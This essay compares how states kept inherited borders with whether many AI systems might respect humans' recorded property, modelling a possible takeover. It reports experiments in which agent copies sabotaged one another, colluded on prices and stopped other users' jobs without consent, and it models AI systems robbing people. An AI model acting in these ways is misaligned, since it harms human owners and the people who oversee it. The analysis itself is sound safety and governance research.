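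Carter and Goemans probably also draw too sharp a contrast between old lines and nationalism. *Replication Data for: Shaping States into Nations* (2023) accompanies a study of Europe's ethnic map since 1855. The researchers treated the continent as a network of points and examined which ones belonged to the same state. Two points on opposite sides of an ethnic boundary were more likely to be in different states, or to end up in different states later, and secession was an important reason. Asia showed a similar pattern, but Africa and the Americas did not.

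Both findings can be true, because Soviet and Yugoslav leaders had set up many of their republics as homelands for particular peoples. A republic that left along its administrative line was often also roughly following an ethnic boundary, so the two are hard to tell apart. African and Spanish American borders are a cleaner test, and nationalism seems to explain much less there.

### Governments that did not reach their own borders

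The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. Many African governments after independence did not meet that standard, yet their states survived. *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982) explained this by distinguishing empirical statehood, which is actual control of land and people, from juridical statehood, which is recognition by other states. A government with little control could survive because other states recognized it.

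Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, shows how. In 1977 and 1978 rebels based in Angola invaded its province of Shaba, the former Katanga, and the Zairean army could not drive them out alone. Moroccan troops helped in the first year, and French and Belgian troops in the second. Recognition also allowed President Mobutu Sese Seko's government to borrow money and receive aid on behalf of the whole country, including regions it barely governed. A district taken from a neighbour would have brought in little aid or credit, and it would have needed a garrison.

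Herbst (2000), in *States and Power in Africa*, explains why rulers in Africa had little reason to govern distant land. Much of the continent was sparsely populated, so a road or police post far from the capital served few taxpayers. Rulers before, during and after colonial rule therefore concentrated on a core area and did less elsewhere. In Europe, rulers had a strong reason to tax and defend border provinces because they risked losing a neglected one to a neighbour. Recognised borders largely removed that risk for African governments after independence.

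This differs from shared vulnerability, in which a government leaves its neighbour's land alone because it fears retaliation. A weak government may do so even if nobody could retaliate, because the land would be a burden. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because Hintson and Schultz found that African states with many neighbours made fewer claims, which fits both.

A weak state with few claimants against it would be a better test. Somalia comes close, since its neighbours had little reason to want its land. Though poor, it invaded Ethiopia in 1977. Its government cared more about uniting Somalis than about the expense of ruling them, and the argument from weakness does not rule out such priorities.

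The Spanish American republics are a larger problem for this explanation. Their governments claimed the Amazon and the Chaco but hardly reached either. Weakness may have kept them from acting on many of these claims for decades, since a foreign ministry can publish a map much more easily than an army can occupy a forest. That would fit the finding by Hensel and colleagues that disputes between former Spanish colonies were less likely to become very deadly. But Bolivia and Paraguay, two of the poorest republics, fought a long war over the Chaco in the 1930s.

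Secure borders may also weaken governments. *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* (Hensel and Frederick 2017) notes that most recent research on secure borders has looked for such side effects, including more conflict inside states. If a government can keep its outlying provinces without governing them, it has less reason to build roads there or win the inhabitants' loyalty. African governments may therefore have been weak in 1990 partly because of the Cairo pledge, and only their weakness in the early 1960s can help explain why they made it.

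In Yugoslavia, the governments that wanted to move borders were strong enough to try. But weakness helps explain the position of Bosnia's government, which had lost most of the country to Bosnian Serb forces. It still held a United Nations seat representing all of Bosnia, so it had good reason to insist on the republic's old boundary.

### Recognition and refusal

Weak governments survived on benefits that other states gave and could also refuse. An unrecognised government can't join the United Nations or borrow from the World Bank, and foreign companies risk lawsuits if they buy land or minerals from it. If other states recognise only inherited borders, a conqueror can hold a district for decades without being able to sell, mortgage or develop it on normal terms.

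Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, traced the growth of the rule against changing borders by force. According to Hensel and Frederick's summary, he found that the norm emerged between 1919 and 1945, was accepted by 1975 and became part of international institutions after that. The Western democracies first promoted it through the League of Nations and the Charter of the United Nations. The norm does not determine where a new state's borders run, but it makes the choice at independence matter more, because the state has little chance of correcting them by war afterwards.

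The major powers have had their own reasons to support it. *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* describes an implicit bargain among them since the 1950s, in which each agreed not to change borders by force as long as the others did the same. The article compares this bargain to an arms control agreement and warns that dividing countries case by case to end civil wars would undermine it. Russia has openly broken the bargain by annexing Ukrainian territory since 2014.

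In some cases, outside recognition has helped enforce borders. Turkish troops occupied northern Cyprus in 1974, up to a line that had never been an administrative boundary. When Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a state there in 1983, the UN Security Council called on governments not to recognise it, and only Turkey has done so. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States restored the old state by force. Eritrea, by contrast, left Ethiopia in 1993 with Ethiopia's agreement and within its former colonial border, and joined the United Nations the same year.

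An inherited boundary is not enough to win a new state recognition. Biafra declared independence in 1967 within the boundaries of Nigeria's Eastern Region, but only five governments recognised it, and Nigeria defeated it in 1970. Bangladesh used the provincial boundary of East Pakistan in 1971 and succeeded after the Indian army defeated Pakistan's forces there. Whether a region becomes a state seems to depend on whether the parent state consents or is defeated. Inherited lines matter more for where the new state's borders fall.

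Carter and Goemans's published list of violent border changes can be used as a rough check. It has 28 entries for new states, with some states appearing more than once because they took land from several countries. Of the 20 entries up to 1954, 12 followed an old administrative line. All eight later ones did, from Algeria in 1962 to Eritrea in 1993. People's familiarity with old lines alone gives no obvious reason for this increase. A growing norm would explain it, but eight is a small number, and by then most new states had been colonies or republics with clear boundaries.

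Hensel and Frederick tested the norm more systematically, using territorial claims from 1816 to 2001. They measured its strength mainly by the number of treaty commitments, both the average per state worldwide and the number shared by the two sides in each dispute. Some treaties, such as the Covenant of the League of Nations, only bar members from taking territory by force. Others, such as the 1976 treaty among South-East Asian states, require members to respect one another's territory in every way.

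| What happened to territorial claims | Where treaties barring force were more common | Where treaties requiring full respect for territory were more common |
|---|---|---|
| New claims worldwide | More | Fewer |
| Deadly clashes over existing claims | More on the worldwide measure, no clear change on the shared one | No clear change |
| Claims ending in conquest | No clear change worldwide, perhaps fewer between states that shared treaties | Fewer on both measures |
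| Claims ending in a peaceful agreement | Fewer on the worldwide measure, no clear change on the shared one | Fewer on the worldwide measure, no clear change on the shared one |

The strongest result in the norm's favour concerns conquest. For each additional treaty two rivals shared that required full respect for territory, the odds that their claim would end by military action in a given year were about two thirds lower. But the same treaties did not make deadly clashes rarer. Governments apparently went on fighting over land but were less often able to keep it, roughly as one would expect if the pressure came from outsiders. Hensel and Frederick also cite earlier work by Hensel, Allison and Khanani, who found that worldwide support for the norm was a better predictor of fewer violent territorial conflicts than whether the two rivals had signed such treaties themselves.

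The result for new claims is less secure. Treaties requiring full respect for territory spread after the mid-1960s, just as the number of states was growing quickly, so the model of new claims has to separate the effects of two simultaneous changes. It also doesn't control for nuclear weapons or the growth of trade, which belong to the same decades. The paper is also inconsistent about conquest after 1975, reporting an increase in a footnote and a decrease in the discussion.

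Outside recognition can't explain much about Spanish America, because the republics adopted colonial lines long before the norm existed. No outside power made Chile return the Litoral to Bolivia. In Africa, outsiders helped mainly by supporting existing governments, as the UN did against Katanga, but most African governments made few claims that anyone needed to refuse. The best evidence for this explanation comes from Yugoslavia, where the Bosnian Serbs could not turn their military gains into a recognised state.

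Outside governments chose the republic lines in Yugoslavia partly because some ministers feared separatism at home, but the lines' familiarity probably helped too. The twelve European Community governments needed one policy quickly. The republics were already on the map, while any new line through Bosnia would have started an argument among the twelve as well as among the Yugoslavs. An obvious line is useful to the people who enforce a settlement, even when the parties to the dispute reject it.

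### How arbitrary were African borders?

All these explanations try to answer why leaders would keep borders that foreigners had drawn without regard to the people living there. Keeping them would be less puzzling if the borders had been more sensible than their reputation suggests, and Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024) argue in *Endogenous Colonial Borders* that in Africa they often were. The three political scientists compiled histories of all 107 borders between pairs of African territories and mapped 46 states that had existed before colonial rule.

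The Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885 dealt with borders in just one part of Africa, the Congo region, although European diplomats are often said to have divided the whole continent there with rulers and blank maps. By 1887, only 7 per cent of the continent's borders had taken their final form. The median border first appeared in 1891 and reached its final form in 1908, so European officials had about two decades after Berlin to learn about the places they were dividing.

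The European powers had a selfish reason to learn where the borders between African kingdoms lay. They had agreed that whoever signed a recognised treaty with an African ruler acquired a claim to that ruler's whole domain, so each power wanted to show that the rulers it had signed with held large domains and that its rivals' rulers held small ones. British agents signed about one treaty a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883, and about 59 a year over the next decade. To use these treaties, officials had to find out where these borders were, and African rulers and translators could influence what they were told.

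The border between Nigeria and Niger began with a treaty that a British company signed in 1885 with the ruler of the Sokoto Caliphate, a large Muslim state. In 1890 Britain and France agreed that Britain should have everything that belonged to Sokoto, but they knew so little about its extent that they drew a straight line from the Niger River to Lake Chad. French officials later learned that Maradi and Zinder, south of that line, were independent of Sokoto. A 1904 treaty left both to France, and the new border followed towns and roads.

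Across the continent, Paine and colleagues found that a historical political frontier had directly affected 66 of the 107 borders, or 62 per cent. Rivers, lakes and their watersheds were a main feature of 63 per cent of borders, and straight lines of 37 per cent. Straight lines were a main feature of 78 per cent of borders in the desert and 24 per cent elsewhere.

The researchers also divided Africa into more than 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator. After they accounted for geography and other influences, a square on the edge of a precolonial state had a 24 per cent chance of containing a modern border, compared with 14 per cent for other squares. A square wholly inside such a state had only a 7 per cent chance, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere. Europeans thus tended to draw borders around African states rather than through them.

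These results show that the borders were not random, but not that they were just. The figure of 62 per cent depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a direct effect, and a frontier could affect one stretch of a border without determining the rest. The figure also includes frontiers that white settlers and the Ottoman empire had created. Precolonial African states affected 47 borders, or 44 per cent of the total. Many Africans lived outside such states, and Europeans divided them more freely. After the First World War, British and French officials considered reuniting the Ewe people, whom the border between British and French Togoland had split. They decided against it because the Ewe had no clear political frontier.

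The Somalis had the same problem. President Osman could point to a common language and shared pastures but not to a single Somali kingdom whose borders the Europeans had ignored. His complaint is therefore compatible with the findings of Paine and colleagues. The colonial borders served peoples with centralised states better than those without, and a leader's view of the borders in 1964 may have depended partly on whether the peoples living near them had had such states.

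The findings weaken Herbst's earlier argument that Africa had few natural or political frontiers that a better map could follow. Africa seems to have had more of them than he allowed, but colonial officials had already used many, so reformers still have few obviously better lines to choose from. In Rwanda, Britain and Belgium even corrected a border they had proposed in 1922. It cut off Gisaka, a region that had belonged to the Rwandan kingdom, and the two governments moved the border to the Kagera River after the kingdom's ruler and Catholic missionaries protested.

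New borders also do less for ethnic unity than their supporters hope. Fearon points out in *The bad borders meme* that southern Sudan is almost as ethnically diverse as Sudan was before the separation. Anyone who blames Sudan's wars on a border that forced different peoples together would have to make the same complaint about South Sudan.

The findings may also explain part of the stability that Carter and Goemans observed, since people may respect a border because it follows a lake or the edge of a kingdom, and not because it is old. Borders elsewhere were seldom arbitrary either. Spanish officials had grouped towns under the courts and governors that served them, and the Yugoslav Partisans had considered where Croats and Serbs formed majorities. Still, most of the leaders who inherited these borders had not drawn them. The clearest exception is Ethiopia, where Emperor Menelik II defeated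 Italy in 1896 and then negotiated much of the country's border himself.

### Comparing the three episodes

The explanations concern partly different questions. A ready-made line can explain where a border ran, vulnerability and weakness can explain why governments did not try to move it, and outside recognition can explain why those that tried often failed. One episode can therefore support more than one explanation.

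| Explanation | Spanish America | Africa | Yugoslavia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Poor fit: vulnerable states made as many claims as others | Good fit: states with more neighbours made fewer claims | Poor fit: Bosnia had no claim with which to threaten Serbia |
| A ready-made line | Good fit where Spanish records were clear, but unclear records led to disputes | Partial fit: one date gave all the leaders a common answer, but it did not tell them where every line ran | Partial fit: outsiders needed an obvious line, but Serbia's leaders rejected it |
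| Weak governments | Mixed: governments with little reach made many claims but fought few very deadly wars | Good fit, but hard to separate from vulnerability | Poor fit: Serbia and Croatia were strong enough to fight for land |
| Outside recognition | Poor fit: nobody reversed Chile's conquests | Partial fit: outsiders supported existing states against secession | Good fit: outsiders refused to accept any other line |
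| **Best supported** | A ready-made line | Shared vulnerability and weak governments together | Outside recognition |

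## Why many AI systems might keep an inherited allocation

Suppose that many AI systems run most of an economy's factories, banks and data centres. Their aims differ, and none is strong enough to overpower the rest, but together they could take anything they wanted. Almost every asset already has a recorded owner, nearly always a person, firm or state. The AI systems might still keep this division, much as rival governments kept the borders they inherited from a former empire.

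The comparison is between two bargaining problems. Uti possidetis juris has no legal force over private property, so no court could use it to assign shares or computers.

The argument also fails if one system dominates, because a system that could defeat all the others would not need their agreement. Guive Assadi accepts this in *The case for AI property rights*. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without new chips, at 5 to 10 per cent, though he calls the estimates behind that figure extremely noisy.

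### What freezing would mean

In a frozen allocation, each asset belongs to whoever owned it on a chosen day, until that owner transfers it or loses it under existing rules, such as those on tax or bankruptcy. That day serves the same purpose as the critical date in a border dispute.

For every kind of asset, this definition keeps the rules by which holdings change hands. It is less strict than freezing the holdings themselves, which would prevent anyone from ever gaining or losing anything.

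| Asset | Where the record is | If the holding stays the same | If only the rules stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Land registers and deeds | The owner keeps the field | The owner may sell the field, and the state may tax it |
| Company shares | Share registers | The shareholder keeps the same fraction of the company | The company may issue new shares or go bankrupt |
| Bank balances | The bank's ledger | The customer keeps the same sum | Inflation may make the sum worthless |
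| Computing power | Title to the chips, and contracts for their use | The firm keeps its machines, which soon wear out | Competitors may build more and better machines |

The looser version is closer to uti possidetis juris, which also allows changes by consent, but it gives present owners much less protection. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems may own capital, they will end up with all of it even if everyone respects human property, because the best investors will get the best returns. Governments could also change who owns what under the existing rules. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) classifies the main proposals for sharing wealth if AI takes over much of human work. A legislature that adopted one of them would move holdings on a vast scale without breaking the freeze.

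### The argument and where it comes from

The argument has five steps:

1. The systems have partly conflicting aims, so they want the same assets for different purposes.
2. Fighting over assets is costly to them.
3. They need some allocation that all of them can identify.
4. The recorded human allocation is the only complete one available.
5. So they keep it.

Parts of this argument are older than today's AI. Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson expected people to live comfortably on their savings if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people. He said little about why they would, and steps 2 to 4 suggest a reason.

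The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a different route to peace in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They would give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. People and AI systems could then trade, and the gains from many small bargains would eventually exceed anything either side could win by violence. This depends on people having something to sell, not on AI systems needing a common list of owners.

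Assadi's argument is the closest to the five steps. He calls secure property a "focal point in a coordination game", the kind of obvious answer that Thomas Schelling's bargainers settle on. In his account, the owners don't need to work or trade to keep their property. An AI system would leave it alone because a successful seizure would make the system's own property less safe.

None of these writers appears to have compared human holdings to inherited borders, though some have compared AI systems to states. Salib and Goldstein's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI likens the rights they propose to those of corporations and nation-states. The essay *On Owning Galaxies* accepts that AI systems might respect one another's property the way countries uphold international law, because doing so often takes fewer resources than war. It denies that people would be parties to this arrangement,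 but whether the systems would want it is a separate question.

### Copies with different instructions

Many of the systems might be copies of a single model. If copies share their aims, step 1 is false, and they could treat everything they control as one estate.

An experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives some reason to doubt that copies of a model would agree. Three copies of one model worked on the same server. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another.

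The researchers ran this 120 times for each model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one copy locking the others out or reached no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these a copy first won by force and then backed down.

Different instructions were enough to make identical models oppose one another. An economy in which each copy works for a different owner would therefore contain conflicting aims, even if one developer had made every copy. The objection still applies to copies that share some lasting aim of their own and care more about it than about their instructions. Some Mythos 5 copies did give up what their users had asked for in order to make peace, which is bad for those users.

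Agents with partly conflicting aims can also share an interest against somebody else. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's prices through the public listings when they didn't.

### Why costs alone do not prevent a fight

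Two parties may fight even when both know that fighting harms them both. Salib and Goldstein show this with a game between humans and AI systems, and the same payoffs can describe two AI systems. They assume that attacks destroy some of what the parties are fighting over, and that it is better to attack than to be attacked.

| | The second system keeps the peace | The second system attacks |
|---|---|---|
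| **The first system keeps the peace** | 3,000 each | First gets 0, second gets 5,000 |
| **The first system attacks** | First gets 5,000, second gets 0 | 1,000 each |

The first system does better by attacking in either case. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the second stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the second attacks. The same is true for the second system, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a publicly known list of owners cannot solve it, because each system would still gain by ignoring the list.

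Step 2 therefore needs the stronger claim that a system which attacks a peaceful neighbour ends up worse off than if it had kept the peace. Repeated trade could make this true. Suppose it raises the value of lasting peace to 6,000 for each system and changes nothing else. Attacking a peaceful neighbour still brings 5,000, so keeping the peace is now the better choice. But a system that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting. Peace and war are now both stable, as in Hintson and Schultz's model of borders, and the outcome depends on what each system expects of the other. A shared list can help by showing each system what keeping the peace would involve.

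The systems also have to notice when one of them breaks the peace, which should be fairly easy on Earth and much harder in space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, systems in nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years.

Rapid change is a more direct danger for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein describe how a party that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later has a reason to attack while it still can. They are writing about people and AI, but an older AI system facing a faster-growing newer one would be in the same position.

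An AI system may also gain more from seizure than a state gains from conquest. In AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan observed that an AI system could run more copies of itself on captured computers, which no human conqueror can do with captured land. Assadi answered that the victims could destroy the computers, which are much easier to break than land. Filan thought owners would protect valuable computers better, and the two did not settle the question.

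Assadi's main historical evidence that seizure is damaging comes from Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the collapse the confiscations caused.

Finally, a system with no holdings has nothing to lose when others lose theirs, much like Somalia in its border claims. Today's AI systems belong to companies that may switch them off or retrain them. Salib and Goldstein argue that further penalties cannot deter a system that already expects this. Like Assadi, they propose giving AI systems property, partly so that the systems have something to lose. Without such a change, step 2 may hold only for systems that act faithfully for owners who have something to lose.

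### Agreeing without a ready-made answer

Agents that share something without any rule for dividing it can waste nearly all of it. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, making 2.4 million in one run to get 117 jobs accepted. This supports step 3, but AI systems might be able to invent an allocation instead of inheriting one.

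Some AI agents can settle on a common answer without any prior agreement. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random from groups of 24. The two agents each chose a letter from the same list of ten without conferring, and each gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. With three of the four language models tested, the whole group settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups using the oldest model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

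The result supports step 3 by showing that a group can converge without a central authority. It is a difficulty for step 4, because these agents needed no inherited answer. However, the agents owned nothing and had no reason to prefer one letter to another. Rivals dividing data centres each want a different answer, which makes agreement far harder.

Conventions also varied in how easily a minority could overturn them. Ashery and colleagues started some groups with full agreement on one of two letters, then added agents that always used the other. Depending on the model and the letter, the newcomers had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group to convert everyone. One model's agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any newcomers. An allocation that rested only on habit might be just as easy to upset, though owners with something to lose would presumably resist more than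 these agents did.

AI systems may also bargain better than governments, or commit more firmly to their agreements. Assadi expects them to coordinate better than people but not perfectly. A negotiating party may be unable to prove its strength without giving away an advantage, or to guarantee its future conduct. Sharing source code would help only a little, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. The parties could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it, and a less capable party might not know how to check for one.

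In several runs with Mythos 5, the copies fighting over the server used a simpler method. They agreed to measure how well the program performed in each language and to give the winner control of it. In one of these runs, the copy that proposed the contest expected to win, and the losers accepted the result.

Even skilled bargainers have reasons to start from an existing allocation. They cannot renegotiate every field and bank account at once, and each needs to know what it will have if the talks fail. An inherited allocation would give them a default, as uti possidetis juris does for borders. But the better AI systems become at making and keeping agreements, the more of that allocation they are likely to change. Two governments can trade a valley without asking its inhabitants, and AI systems might trade people's assets without asking the owners.

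### Rival lists and gaps in the records

Step 4 is too strong. The systems could divide everything in proportion to the chips each one runs on, or by military strength. They could also let each system keep whatever it currently operates. That would be uti possidetis de facto, the rule Brazil preferred, and it can be applied without archival records.

Something like this happened when Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together. Agents running two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided most clashes by working almost entirely in their own files. Agents running the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had worked on the same files and often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. AI agents can evidently discover for themselves the rule of keeping to what they already work on.

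A rule that divides assets by strength has to be applied again whenever the systems' strength changes. A system that doubles its computing power can demand a larger share, and its rivals have to decide whether to believe its figures. If ownership instead follows a record made on a fixed day, no system can gain a larger share by growing stronger afterwards or by bluffing. The record also lists an owner for each asset, whereas dividing by strength does not settle who gets which asset.

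Assadi considers other lists, including one that recognises only owners with superhuman powers of coordination. He thinks that list would be hard to use if there were many kinds of AI at different levels of skill, because nobody could say where the line fell. A list that recognised only AI owners would be much clearer. The value of a frozen allocation to people depends on whether the systems would choose that AI-only list, but existing records could supply much of the list either way.

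Those records also have gaps. *On Owning Galaxies* calls property rights "entries in government databases" that people already routinely ignore. Much of the world's land has never been registered. Shares are often held in the name of a bank or broker acting for someone else. One firm may own a set of chips that a second has pledged against a loan and a third has rented for years. Overlapping claims to a data centre could cause disputes, as overlapping Spanish jurisdictions did in South America.

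AI systems could search the documents far faster than the lawyers who spent decades in Spanish archives, but speed would not help where the documents contradict each other. If a government has confiscated a company, the government's register lists one owner, while a foreign court may still recognise another. More careful reading cannot settle that conflict, just as no Spanish decree could bind Brazil. The systems would need courts or arbitrators as well as a list of holdings, and they would have to agree on which courts or arbitrators to use.

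A weaker version of step 4 is easier to defend. The human records are the most detailed allocation available, and they are already in use. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* argued that money might keep its value through a rapid transition to advanced AI partly because "nobody has time to change it". The commenter assumed that the AI systems would still follow their developers' specifications, so the argument is weaker for systems with aims of their own. But any replacement would still have to be drawn up while the economy was running on the existing records.

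### What agents have done with shared resources

If steps 1 to 4 hold in these weaker forms, keeping the human allocation is one stable outcome among several. No experiment has tested whether AI systems would choose it, but one recent study shows how agents treat what others already hold.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. In every scenario, several users wanted more of something than was available. The paper compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when the agents in a team could message each other.

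| What the users shared | Measure of success | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent for all (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| Time to add software fixes before a release | Share of the best possible value | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% / 65.3% | 84.3% / 74.2% |

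Separate agents did worse in each case. The gap may shrink if developers train agents for this kind of work instead of relying on prompts, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts.

The software case gives step 4 some support. Without guidance, the agents seldom put the most valuable fixes first. The researchers then told them the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent, which began by dropping the lowest-priority fix. These teams reached 97 per cent of the best possible value, more than the single agent had. Opus 5 teams did about as well when they had the order of priority but no lead. A complete ranking that everyone could see removed most of the difficulty, although the researchers ran the version with a lead only five times per scenario. The ranking also came from a manager with authority over the release, and it suited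 the group's purpose. AI systems might not see either advantage in a list of human owners.

Models differed in how much they respected what others already held. In the computing case, agents could stop or shrink other users' jobs. Teams of GPT and Qwen agents did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 teams averaged 0.59 times and Opus 5 teams never did. These agents all faced the same kind of shortage, so the difference probably comes from how developers trained them. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them.

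A software check protected users better than written rules. In another setting, groups of users shared a food order or a booking, and agents often overrode what another user had asked for. House rules against this helped, but the overrides continued. Paliskara and colleagues changed the ordering system so that no agent could check out before reading its messages. When they reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed, the teams honoured the request 73.1 per cent of the time with the check and 45.5 per cent without it. By analogy, a frozen allocation may depend less on AI systems' approval than on banks and registries refusing transfers that the owner has not authorised.

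The clinic is the closest parallel to an inherited allocation, because routine patients already held every appointment. To see an urgent patient in time, an agent had to move one of them to a new slot. Opus 5 teams managed this in most cases. When they failed, it was usually because an agent had booked the urgent patient for a later day and left the existing appointments alone. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call, success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. A few sentences of instruction removed most of the agents' reluctance to disturb existing bookings, which had not come from any balance of power between them.

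## Whether a frozen allocation would protect human owners

AI systems could keep using human property records but stop recognizing the humans as owners. After Spanish America became independent, many of the old provincial lines survived as borders, but the king whose officials had drawn them lost the land on both sides. How well a frozen allocation would protect people therefore depends on which party in the border cases they would resemble.

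### Heirs, former rulers or inhabitants

In the most hopeful comparison, human owners correspond to the successor states. Peru took over the land of its old viceroyalty, and each person or firm would likewise keep whatever the records listed as theirs on the chosen day. The comparison holds if AI systems act faithfully as agents for human owners. A system that runs a pension fund's warehouses would be like a Peruvian customs officer, who works at the border but owns none of the country. Disputes would be between human owners, with AI systems working for each side.

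An agent that seeks nothing for itself can still give away what its owner wanted, as some copies of Mythos 5 did to end a conflict on Anthropic's shared server.

A freeze would also help only people who already own something. If machines replaced most human labour and the law protected property, capital would earn all of the income, according to *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of a chapter in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom noted that about 30 per cent of people in Denmark and Sweden reported owing more than they owned. He thought that pensions, taxes or charity could still make such people rich, but a freeze alone would preserve their debts.

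Human owners might instead end up like the king of Spain. The republics used his decrees to divide his land among themselves and gave none of it back to him. Similarly, two AI systems that run rival companies might each take their own company's ships, using the human register to tell which ships are which. The register would settle disputes between the systems just as well if they then struck out the human names. So although the usefulness of human records is the main reason to expect AI systems to keep them, it does not protect the people listed in them.

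This comparison fits systems that have aims of their own, already operate the assets and no longer need anyone's permission. Private property normally survives a change of sovereign, so people might still own their homes after they stopped ruling. But AI systems that had displaced human governments would have to choose to keep that rule.

The third possibility is that people resemble the Mapuche or the Andaquíes, who lived on land that already belonged in law to a republic, according to the formula the Swiss arbitrators stated in 1922. Argentina and Chile divided the far south by treaty in 1881, while their armies were conquering the people who lived there. Humans would be in this position if AI systems recognised one another as owners but did not recognise human owners. They might go on living in their houses, and some might live well, but they would have no say when two systems traded the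 district.

| People resemble | Facts about AI systems that would make this fit | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Successor states | The systems act faithfully for human owners, who can replace them | Their recorded holdings |
| The departing sovereign | The systems have their own aims and already operate the assets | Nothing, although the systems divide the assets along human lines |
| Inhabitants without title | The systems recognise only one another as owners | Whatever the new owners allow |

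A shareholder with a faithful AI agent would be an heir, while a neighbour with no assets might live under an arrangement that other people's agents had made.

AI systems might also own property alongside people, as proposed by Guive Assadi and by Salib and Goldstein. People and AI systems would then all be heirs, but people would probably be the weakest.

### Three AI systems and a party that cannot retaliate

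Weak states in Africa kept their land partly because stronger neighbours feared losing land of their own. Hintson and Schultz's model of mutual vulnerability can show whether the same fear would protect human owners. Their model covers only states, so the extension to AI systems is this report's own, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose three AI systems form a cycle in which each could take a data centre from the next. Each would gain 2 a year from taking it and lose 4 a year once another system took something from it. Each leaves the next alone if its patience, δ, is at least 2 / 4 = 0.5.

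The model can also include people, who own things but cannot retaliate. Each system can take 1 unit a year from them but uses up 0.5 doing so, for a net gain of 0.5. If the systems regard any seizure, from anyone, as the end of restraint, a system that robs people will lose 4 a year whatever else it does, so it does better to rob its neighbour too. Its total gain is then 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the threshold rises to 2.5 / 4 = 0.625.

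A system with a δ of 0.7 weighs a gain of 2.5 against a loss worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so it leaves everyone alone. People are safe even though they pose no threat, because each system is deterred by the others.

This protection disappears if the systems can take enough from people. If each system can take 3 units from people and still loses 0.5 doing so, its total gain is 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 and the threshold is 4.5 / 4 = 1.125, which no amount of patience can meet. The systems rob people and one another, and each still ends up 0.5 a year better off.

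Both results assume that robbing people ends restraint among the systems. But the systems could form an "island of stability" that excludes people and stay at peace with one another. The threshold among the systems would then stay at 0.5, and each would take what it could from people without fearing the others.

| What each system can take from people | Threshold if robbing people ends restraint | Result for people in that case, if δ is 0.7 | Result for people if the systems treat it as a separate matter |
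|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | No loss | No loss |
| 1 unit, at a cost of 0.5 | 0.625 | No loss | They lose 1 unit to each system |
| 3 units, at a cost of 0.5 | 1.125 | They lose 3 units to each system | They lose 3 units to each system |

All three systems would prefer to treat human property separately. When each can take 1 unit, doing so brings it 0.5 a year, while restraint towards everyone brings nothing extra. When each can take 3 units, doing so brings it 2.5 a year, compared with 0.5 from a general scramble. States in a closed cycle have no such option, because every state that could lose land is also part of the arrangement.

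Separation also makes peace among the systems easier to keep. With a δ of 0.6, they would leave one another alone in a world without people, but if robbing people counted as a general breach, the extra temptation would start a fight among them.

At a δ of 0.7, people are protected only if each system's net gain from robbing them is at most 0.8. They could meet that limit without becoming poorer by making their property harder to take. If a system used up 2.5 units to seize 3, its net gain would fall back to 0.5 and the threshold for δ to 0.625. Banks that refuse unauthorised transfers and chips that run only with the owner's key would both reduce the gain from robbery. But if the systems treated human property separately, any gain at all would be worth taking.

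### Would robbing people set a precedent?

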